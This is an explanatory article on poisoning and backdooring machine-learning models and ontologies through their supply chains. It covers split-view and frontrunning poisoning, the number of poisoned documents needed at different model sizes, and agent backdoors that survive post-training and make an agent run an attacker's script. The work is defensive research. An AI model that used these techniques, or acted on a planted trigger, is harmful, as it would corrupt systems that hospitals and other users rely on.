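# Supply-chain attacks on machine-learning and knowledge-based systems: who can inject data or axioms, and which defences apply

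## What is a supply-chain attack on a system that learns or reasons?

A supply-chain attack corrupts an upstream source, which is any dataset, model, ontology, rule set or software package that a system's builder takes from outside. The attacker, who has no access to the deployed system itself, tampers with the source where it is published, and the builder downloads and installs the damaged copy. *DiffusionHijack* (2026), a paper about tampering with the random numbers that image-generating models rely on, defines the attack in the usual way, as malicious code or data entering a trusted upstream component and compromising the systems downstream.

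Ordinary software has the same weakness, but machine-learning and knowledge-based systems are more exposed because their builders take in content as well as code from other people. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from example records. A knowledge-based system stores explicit statements about a domain and uses logic to derive conclusions from them.

### From raw data to a deployed model

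A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The stages of developing a language model are data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment, and different organisations often handle different stages.

Data collection means copying text from a very large number of places, mostly public web pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Nobody can read that much, and a stranger may have written something on any of the sites it came from.

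In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token of this text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and over the whole corpus the model learns grammar, facts and habits of expression. Few organisations can afford pretraining, so most builders start from a pretrained model that one of those organisations has released. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a smaller set of records suited to a particular task, such as questions with good answers, or people's rankings of alternative answers. At deployment, the builder builds the model into an application, often connects it to documents or databases, and lets users send it inputs.

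To measure how much outside code AI systems depend on, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers the route from data to running service. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A fine-tuned model also depends on the model it started from, and a merged model depends on all the models whose weights it combines.

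Poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing records so that whatever learns or reasons from them goes wrong. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes a model-poisoning experiment in which researchers planted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a language model's weights. They validated the attack on a set of 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloaded such a model and tested it with ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect it.

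A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which makes it even harder to notice. The trigger may be a phrase, a small square of white pixels in an image, or a situation the system encounters. Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

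### From axioms to conclusions

A knowledge-based system can work without a training stage. Its builder loads statements written in a formal language and runs a program called a reasoner, which draws conclusions from them. The general statements form an ontology, a machine-readable set of definitions and axioms about the classes and relations of a domain. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. A knowledge graph usually holds the particular facts, as entities joined by named relations. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (patient 12, is allergic to, penicillin).

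Builders seldom write all of this themselves. They import a published ontology, which may import others in turn, and the loading software gathers them all. A standard reasoner then treats every axiom alike, whoever wrote it. The builder adds local facts, and the application queries the combined store.

An entailment is a conclusion that must be true if the axioms and facts a system holds are all true. Suppose an imported ontology contains the axiom that amoxicillin is a penicillin, a local rule forbids giving any penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy, and the local knowledge graph records that patient 12 has that allergy. The reasoner derives that patient 12 must not receive amoxicillin. Nobody entered this conclusion into the system, and it depends on the imported axiom.

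Files pass between organisations all along both routes, and a builder can use two standard tools to check whether a file changed on the way. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued together in 2025, notes that such checks compare a file with what its source published, so they miss any tampering before publication.

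### An invented hospital and its suppliers

Imagine a hospital whose doctors can ask a software assistant whether a patient may safely take a drug. The hospital, the assistant and its suppliers are all invented. The assistant has these parts:

- **A language model.** A company pretrained it on web text and released the weights on a public model hub, where a hospital engineer downloaded them.
- **A fine-tuning dataset.** It holds 20,000 medical questions with answers, which volunteers wrote and still edit on a public site. The engineer took a copy and trained the model further on it.
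- **A drug ontology.** A university group maintains it. It sorts drugs into classes and states which classes provoke the same allergies, and it imports a chemical ontology from a second group. The hospital loads a new release every month.
- **A local knowledge graph.** Hospital staff enter patients' allergies and prescriptions here, so it is no upstream source.

Open-source packages connect the parts. When a doctor asks about amoxicillin for patient 12, the reasoner combines the patient's record with the drug ontology and passes its conclusion to the language model, which words the reply. If the ontology does not cover the question, such as whether to take a tablet with food, the model answers from its training alone. The replies can be traced back to people who wrote web pages, the model company, the volunteers, the two ontology groups and the package maintainers, none of whom the hospital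 employs.

Real systems resemble parts of this one. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines free-text histories of drug reactions with structured pharmaceutical data. Its results so far are on synthetic patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that the allergy alerts in daily use at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital take their drug classes from a third-party database inside the hospital's record software.

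### Access, knowledge, budget and goal

A defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another, so anyone proposing a defence has to specify a threat model. This describes what the attacker can access, what they know, what resources they have and what they want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test a security claim without one.

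An attacker does not always need direct access to the training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies backdoors in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as browsing the web. One attacker it considers poses as a data provider and supplies poisoned records, and another releases a model that already contains the backdoor. A third alters the environment in which a "teacher" model works, so that the teacher's recorded sessions carry the poison into the training set without the attacker ever touching it.

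Carlini and colleagues follow an old rule of cryptography: assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and keep secret only something small that the defender can replace after a leak, such as a key. They were writing about doctored inputs to trained models, but the rule applies equally to training data, so a hospital should not rely on nobody guessing which filter it runs over its data. An upstream attacker may well not know who the customer is, however, since anyone can read the volunteers' dataset but few people know that this hospital trained on it.

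Academic threat models have drawn the most criticism for the budget they assume an attacker has. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the attackers assumed in research papers with survey answers from 271 industrial practitioners. The conditions for all six attack types it examines, including poisoning and backdoors, do occur in industry, but the papers often assumed too capable an attacker, such as a poisoner who could alter an impractically large fraction of the training data. Grosse and colleagues also want threat models to include cost, since an attacker will act only if the gain exceeds the expense. Their survey looked chiefly at whether outsiders can reach a company's own data and models, and they warn that the real exposure may be larger. The invented hospital, for example, lets no outsider edit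 its servers but copies a dataset that any volunteer can edit.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: making a system unusable, making it produce outputs that suit the attacker, and extracting private information. For generative models they add a fourth, bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. Hospital staff would soon notice if an assistant failed completely, but it could keep giving one wrong answer about one drug for months.

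### Attacks on the source and attacks on the running system

Other attackers don't tamper with the sources but attack the deployed system through its inputs. In an evasion attack, they slightly alter an image or a file so that a model misclassifies it. In prompt injection, they insert instructions into the text that a language model reads, and these override the builder's instructions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines attacks on medical models at both stages, through fine-tuning and through prompts to the deployed model.

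An attacker at the input can read each reply and try again, but an upstream attacker usually works without feedback, perhaps months before anyone trains on the poisoned records, and may never learn whether the attack worked. However, a malicious prompt typically affects one conversation, whereas a poisoned source reaches every builder who downloads it and all their users. The damage can also last, as in research cited by Vassilev and colleagues, where backdoors in pretrained models survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Defences against one kind of attack do not automatically work against the other. Carlini and colleagues list backdooring the model among the attacks that defences against doctored inputs do not cover.

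Backdoors are difficult for an upstream attacker to use because someone has to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. A supply-chain attacker doesn't control the inputs, so they have to choose a trigger that innocent users will supply. For example, if the trigger is the name of a particular drug, a doctor can set off the backdoor by asking an ordinary question that mentions it.

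The two ends can overlap. The hospital's assistant consults its drug ontology while it is running, and the NIST taxonomy classifies tampering with material that a generative model reads at run time as an attack on the deployed stage. But an attacker who tampers with the ontology still writes only to a source that someone else publishes, so this is also a supply-chain attack. Cesarano and Monperrus note another overlap: many deployed systems record their users' requests and use them in later training.

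### One record among thousands, one axiom by itself

Training sets a model's weights so as to make the average error over all the records small. With n records z₁ to zₙ, and ℓ(w, z) for the error that weights w make on record z, the training program looks for the w that minimises

(1/n) × [ℓ(w, z₁) + ℓ(w, z₂) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)].

Each record contributes 1/n of the terms, so one false answer in the hospital's set of 20,000 contributes 0.005% of them. Any correct records on the same point move the weights in the opposite direction.

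Averaging protects less than that fraction suggests, because correct records do little to counter poisoned ones on a point they never mention. A backdoor exploits this. If the trigger phrase occurs only in poisoned records, every record that contains it trains the model towards the same behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly warn that poisoning a generative model may take only a relatively small portion of the dataset.

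A classical reasoner does not average over its axioms, so losing a single one can remove a conclusion. If the axiom that amoxicillin is a penicillin is deleted, the warning disappears for patient 12 and every other patient with that allergy, even if the system holds a thousand correct axioms about other drugs. Some systems reduce this risk by attaching probabilities to statements or requiring two sources to agree, and tampering with an axiom does no harm if no query uses it.

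Real allergy alerts depend heavily on such class statements. Masud and colleagues analysed the 101,492 alerts that the Birmingham hospital's system raised in 2023. The prescribed drug matched the recorded allergen itself in only 9.7% of them; the other 90.3% fired because the database placed two different drugs in the same class or allergen group. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems to Detect Antibiotic Allergy* reports a lower but still large share for antibiotics. Of 15,535 alerts, 26.5% concerned the same ingredient, 27.9% the same class and 42.2% a known cross-reaction between drugs. These figures measure how far the alerts depend on classification, not how far patients do. Clinicians in Birmingham overrode 98.9% of their alerts, so losing many of those alerts would have made no difference.

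Axioms do have the advantage that people can read them. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the products of an AI supply chain into symbolic ones, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can work out from the contents, and trained ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. An ontology is symbolic. A pharmacist who checks the hospital's drug ontology before the monthly release goes live can see that the entry for amoxicillin is wrong, but the language model's weights contain no such entry to look up.

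## Who can write to the sources that these systems depend on?

To corrupt a source, an attacker needs write access, which is the power to add, alter or delete its content. Some attackers have much more of it than others. A volunteer on the hospital's question-and-answer site can add a false answer, but the correct answers stay in the dataset. Someone with the password of the drug ontology's lead maintainer can delete the amoxicillin axiom from next month's release, and every hospital that loads the release loses the allergy warning.

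A defender also needs to know whether the attacker can read the rest of the source, how long a change lasts, what it costs to make, and what identity the attacker leaves behind. An attacker who can read the other records can work out how many would contradict a false one.

### Outsiders who publish, edit or buy

Anyone with a website can write to the public web, and through it to any dataset that a developer later copies from there. But publishers control only their own pages, and they seldom know which pages a developer will collect or a quality filter will discard. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature had skipped this problem by assuming that the attacker could already modify the dataset. They found two ways an outsider with little money could be certain of getting data into a dataset.

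A contributor to an open wiki can see the whole source and can add to, change or delete other people's work. Other editors can undo the change, and the site records it under a user name or network address, which may not lead to a real person. Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's public knowledge graph, accepts edits in much the same way as Wikipedia, so an outsider can add facts to it as easily as they can add text to Wikipedia. Many ontology groups let outsiders only propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or rejects.

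An attacker can also take over a source by buying its lapsed domain name. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name while old links still point to it. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals had already bought the domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites loaded code. An attacker can similarly claim an abandoned account name on a file-sharing site if the site allows it to be registered again.

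### Split-view poisoning

Maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies.

In split-view poisoning, the content behind a listed address changes after the maintainer has made the list:

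1. The maintainer's program visits an address, finds a harmless image and records the address with its caption.
2. The owner of the domain later stops paying for it, and the registration lapses.
3. The attacker reads the public list, works out how many of its images each lapsed domain used to host, and buys the domains that offer the most images per dollar.
4. The attacker's server returns a different image at each of the old addresses.
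5. A builder runs a download program over the list. The program fetches the attacker's image, attaches the maintainer's original caption and adds the pair to the training set.

The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the list, because every download after the purchase brings in the new image. But they cannot change the captions or add addresses. This makes it a clean-label attack in NIST's (2025) terminology, meaning that the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Carlini and colleagues worked around this by looking for purchasable domains whose images already had useful captions. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

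At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of each dataset studied by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains had hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the domains collected early had already lapsed.

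Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download the images it lists. To check whether people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the incoming requests, returning only error messages. They counted a download when a single network address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this conservative measure, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

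Ontologies can have the same weakness. An ontology usually names its imports by web address, and the software that loads it may fetch whatever file is at that address at the time. If the hospital's drug ontology imports its chemical ontology from a domain that has lapsed, the domain's new owner supplies the whole file and can delete axioms as well as add them. The new owner has far more power than the buyer of an image address has, because no caption or neighbouring record limits what the file may contain.

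### Frontrunning poisoning

Carlini and colleagues estimated that Wikipedia editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. But developers train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the site that Wikimedia makes on a published schedule. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the snapshot keeps the malicious text even if a moderator repairs the live page an hour later.

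The attacker therefore has to predict when the copying process will reach a particular article. Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran side by side, each working through its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the starting time, and the speed hardly varied from one snapshot to the next. If t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and the previous one started at s₀ and reached the article at s, the predicted time t is

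t ≈ t₀ + (s − s₀).

If the snapshot process reached an article five hours after starting last time, it will probably do so again. Wikimedia did not publish the time at which each article was copied, but the attacker could estimate it from the public edit history. The copying happened after the last edit that appears in the old snapshot and before the first edit missing from it. Those two edits may be days apart on a rarely edited article, but each program copies its articles in sequence, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. The resulting predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes.

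An edit can still fail if it arrives after the article is copied, or so early that someone reverts it first. For each article, Carlini and colleagues took the chance that an edit would survive until the article was copied, or zero if the edit arrived too late. They averaged these values over all articles and chose the lead time that gave the highest average, which was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier targets. The median across the editions was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied.

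The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia is best read as a cautious estimate of how often one well-timed edit would get into a snapshot. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would stop an attacker from poisoning that share of the whole encyclopedia, but an attacker interested in a single article could try again at the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues inferred the speed of reversals from 18 months of edit comments, without making any edits themselves, so the estimate depends on how well those comments identify vandalism.

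An open knowledge graph exported on a regular schedule is vulnerable to the same attack. This study includes no measurements of such a graph, and the success rate would depend on how closely volunteers watch individual facts.

### What has changed since

Both studies describe the datasets and prices of 2022 and 2023. By the time Carlini and colleagues revised the paper in 2024, six of the ten datasets had published hashes of their images, and the program that made about three quarters of the download requests could check them. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

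The paper proposes two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a randomly timed malicious edit, assuming moderators need 2.5 hours to notice vandalism. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would catch more malicious edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would work for general web crawls, which have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

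MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a list of attack techniques against AI systems that the US non-profit still updates, now includes buying expired domains named in datasets. MITRE rates the technique "demonstrated", a step below "realized". In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cites joint reporting that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, but it names no case.

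### Attackers in a trusted position

Someone who steals a maintainer's credentials can do whatever the maintainer can, which often includes adding, changing or deleting anything in the source. The changes carry the maintainer's name, so customers have no reason to question them, and MITRE notes that legitimate credentials make intruders harder to detect. Stealing the credentials can take anything from a lucky guess at a reused password to months of work against a careful target. The maintainer may notice an unfamiliar release within hours, but copies that customers have already downloaded stay in use.

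An attacker inside the build pipeline, the automatic steps that turn reviewed files into the release customers download, can change an ontology after its reviewers have approved it. Rereading the reviewed version won't reveal the change, because that version is still correct. Getting in can be easy. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which store packaged programs ready to run, and 70% of them allowed write access. It also found 1,453 AI models open to exploitation. An attacker who overwrites a package in a writable registry under its existing name can wait for customers' automatic systems to fetch it. According to MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, an entry in the same catalogue, one malicious model or dataset in such a registry may affect many systems.

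Insiders and data vendors don't have to break in. A member of the university group can hide a false axiom in a routine update, and a second reviewer may be the only obstacle. A vendor usually controls only what it delivers and sees only what the customer sends. A labelling service, for example, might receive the hospital's records and choose their labels without knowing what else goes into the training set. Employees and vendors can be traced through their real names and contracts, which should deter many of them, but a false label can pass for an honest mistake.

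A model publisher sets every weight in the file that customers download but cannot see the data they later use to fine-tune it. MITRE describes attackers who release a sound software package, wait until it has many users and then issue a malicious version. An attacker could do the same with a model or an ontology. The account name on a model hub shows which account uploaded a file but may reveal little about the person behind it.

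The operator of a hosting hub, a site that stores and distributes files for many publishers, can alter or delete any of them. It also sees who downloads what, so it could send a corrupted file to one hospital and the correct file to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues exclude this attacker, because their defences assume that maintainers, the people who make snapshots, and downloaders are honest, and that every customer receives the same list. The assumption is reasonable for most commercial hubs, since the operator would risk its whole business, but an employee or an intruder with the operator's access would not be deterred by that risk.

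### Three ways into an agent's training data

An AI agent learns from traces, which record what it observed at each step and what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* examines three places where an attacker can plant a backdoor in such an agent. The backdoor's trigger appears in something the agent observes, such as a web page or a tool's output.

With **poisoned fine-tuning data**, the attacker poses as a data provider. Most steps in a supplied trace are ordinary, but in one the observation contains the trigger and the recorded action is harmful, such as sending a customer's details to an outside server. The attacker has to know what observations look like and which actions the agent's software accepts, because it rejects any others as errors. Agent frameworks usually publish both. The attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the traces and needs no access to the model's weights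 or the training run.

With **a backdoored base model**, the attacker trains a model to perform a particular action when a trigger appears in its input, and publishes the model. A developer then fine-tunes it on their own clean data. The attack works only if the backdoor survives this fine-tuning, and the attacker doesn't know what data the developer will use or how long the training will last.

With **a poisoned environment**, the attacker controls a web page or tool that the developer uses to generate training data, and never supplies a record or a model. Developers often avoid the cost of human demonstrations by having a capable "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, then training a cheaper model on its traces. The attacker puts a trigger in the page or tool, along with instructions that lead the teacher to take a harmful action. The developer's own system adds what the teacher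 saw and did to the training set, and the cheaper model learns to associate the trigger with the action. In an experiment with an agent that used retail tools, the compromised environment affected 5% of about 4,000 traces, adding 200 poisoned examples to the training set. In another, with a web-browsing agent, it affected 2.3% of about 54,000 traces, or 1,242 examples.

*Malice in Agentland* reports success for all three routes. The environment route matters most for the question of who can write, because it lets a web publisher, the weakest of these attackers, get data into a private dataset. It also makes the trigger easier to deliver. Most supply-chain attackers need someone to present it, but here it is already on the attacker's page if the finished agent returns there. The attacker still needs the teacher to visit the page, and a developer would prevent this by collecting traces only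 on copies of websites that it hosts itself.

### The attackers compared

In the table below, the domain price and the speed of reversals come from Carlini and colleagues, and the other entries follow from what each position allows.

| Attacker | Training data and models | Axioms and facts | Sees the rest? | How long the change lasts | Cost | Identity left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Adds pages; alters or deletes only their own | Adds facts only where a program extracts them from web pages | Rarely | Until the next crawl; indefinitely in existing copies | Almost nothing | Domain and hosting records |
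| Contributor to an open source | Adds, alters and deletes | The same in an open graph; often only proposals in an ontology | Yes | Often minutes on the live site; indefinitely in a snapshot | Time | User name or network address, with edit history |
| Buyer of a lapsed domain or account name | Replaces or removes files at old addresses; cannot edit captions | Can replace a whole imported file | Sees the public list | While they hold the name; longer in copies | Under $60 a year for 0.01% of a large image list in 2023 | Registration and payment records |
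| Thief of a maintainer's credentials | Adds, alters and deletes whatever the maintainer can | The same | Usually all | Until someone notices; longer in copies | Varies widely | The maintainer's, plus login records |
| Someone inside the build pipeline | Alters or deletes anything that passes through | The same, after review | Whatever passes through | Every release until someone removes them | A break-in; little if the store is open | Build logs, unless they can edit these |
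| Insider or data vendor | Insider: most of the source. Vendor: its own deliveries or labels | The same | Insider: usually. Vendor: rarely | Until an audit finds it | A job or a contract | Legal name |
| Model publisher | Sets all the weights | None directly; may supply a model that extracts facts for a graph | Not the customer's data | As long as customers use the model, if it survives fine-tuning | Training or altering a model | Hub account, possibly false |
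| Hub operator | Alters or deletes any hosted file | The same | Everything hosted, and who downloads it | As long as it runs the hub | Little for the operator; high for an outsider | A known company, but perhaps no public trace of the change |

One person can occupy several rows. Someone who steals a hub employee's password gains the operator's powers, and a patient contributor may become a maintainer.

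### How NIST, MITRE and the eight-country guidance divide the field

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of learning and what the attacker controls. For predictive models it lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code; a possible limit on control of the labels; and the ability to query the model. For generative models it lists four, including "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model reads while running. It defines control of training data as inserting or modifying records and doesn't mention deleting them. This omission is fairly harmless for a large training set but serious for a store of axioms.

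NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to ordinary cybersecurity. Its taxonomy therefore covers only the changes that credential thieves, pipeline intruders and hostile hub operators ultimately make. A security team could use it to classify the poisoned records a thief left behind, but would need other guidance to work out how the thief got in.

MITRE covers more of that ground because it classifies attackers' actions. Its July 2026 edition lists sixteen tactics, including credential theft. Its entry for AI supply-chain compromise covers hardware, software, data, models, container registries and the tools that agents use. Under data, it also describes tampering through an outside labelling service. But classifying by action does not distinguish a dishonest labelling company from an honest one that an intruder has broken into. The customer needs a different remedy in each case,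 because better login security at the vendor would stop only the intruder.

The eight-country guidance, which NCSC New Zealand also publishes and the Australian Cyber Security Centre updated in March 2026, covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services in turn. It gives a question to ask about each risk and refers readers to the NIST and MITRE classifications. This arrangement suits a buyer with a list of suppliers, but the guidance makes little distinction between attackers. Its advice to use trusted and reputable sources helps against an unknown model publisher but not against someone who has stolen a reputable maintainer's password. Its question about third-party services concerns their "poor cyber hygiene", which covers a careless hub operator better than a hostile one.

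None of the three clearly covers people who write ontologies and knowledge graphs. NIST divides AI into predictive and generative systems, and a reasoner that applies axioms is neither. The closest NIST entry is knowledge-base poisoning, where "knowledge base" means a collection of documents that a language model searches before answering. NIST treats this as a form of prompt injection, but a false axiom contains no instructions, and a reasoner would draw the wrong conclusion from it even without a language model.

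MITRE's entry for data is broad enough to include an ontology, but it discusses training data, malware and labels. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) reports the addition of a technique called "Erode Database Integrity", which comes closer, though MITRE classes it as damage an attacker does rather than a way of getting in. The eight-country guidance mentions knowledge bases once, as something organisations have to maintain. A hospital could follow all three documents carefully, vet its language model and its 20,000 training questions, and never check who can edit the drug ontology it loads every month.

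## How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Before 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of data needed to poison pretraining as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. A common rule of thumb allows 20 training tokens per parameter (weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of that would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and a larger model would require more. But if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, the attacker needs the same number however large the training set is.

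### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the two possibilities by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran each setup with three random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

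The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

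With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training data was

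250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens. The share fell more than twentyfold between the smallest model and the largest, yet the attack worked equally well on both. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

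They also tested a subtler behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. For this, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples reached similar success rates.

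The attack needed more than 250 poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each training batch, perhaps because the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times and is updated only once per batch. When they filled whole batches with poison, a high success rate took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or some 4,100 in all, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would get the more efficient arrangement, with poison spread thinly across many batches, without trying.

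### Fine-tuning takes fewer records

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and contractors or volunteers often write them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on records that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed how many poisoned records the attack needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service to switch into German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records.

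They then searched for a formula to fit the results. For Llama, with n records of which k are poisoned, they obtained

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at 86%. A larger n lowers the rate, but only slightly. Solving for k shows that the number of poisoned records needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 records to 100,000 adds

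ln(ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1,000) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned records, whatever success rate below the ceiling the attacker wants. That is why the title of the paper has "near-constant" and not "constant". Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to datasets much larger than those they tested.

The developer's settings matter more than the size of the dataset. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues reduced it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker doesn't know this setting and would have to add extra poisoned records to allow for it. Even 90 false answers would be 0.45% of the invented hospital's 20,000 training questions.

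### Clean training weakens some backdoors

Most models go through more training after the poisoned stage. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not work out the pattern from three cases. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned records at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean records afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

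Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, who knew that the backdoor involved German. The hospital would not know which misbehaviour to train its assistant against.

Souly and colleagues say they did not show that a pretraining attack survives realistic post-training, the training a developer does after pretraining. An attack that makes a raw pretrained model produce gibberish may therefore have no effect in the product people use.

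### A planted command that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They targeted an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one memorised command lets them do almost anything the agent has permission to do.

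The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and followed the design of Qwen3, an open model family. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on terminal commands and general questions, training on people's preferences for safer answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing terminal tasks.

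The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. Users who work with that company's files type such paths themselves, so the attacker avoids the main difficulty with supply-chain backdoors, which is getting the trigger into the agent's input.

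The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries, and the share of individual tries on which it did so. Each figure is averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary path, any of 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
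| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

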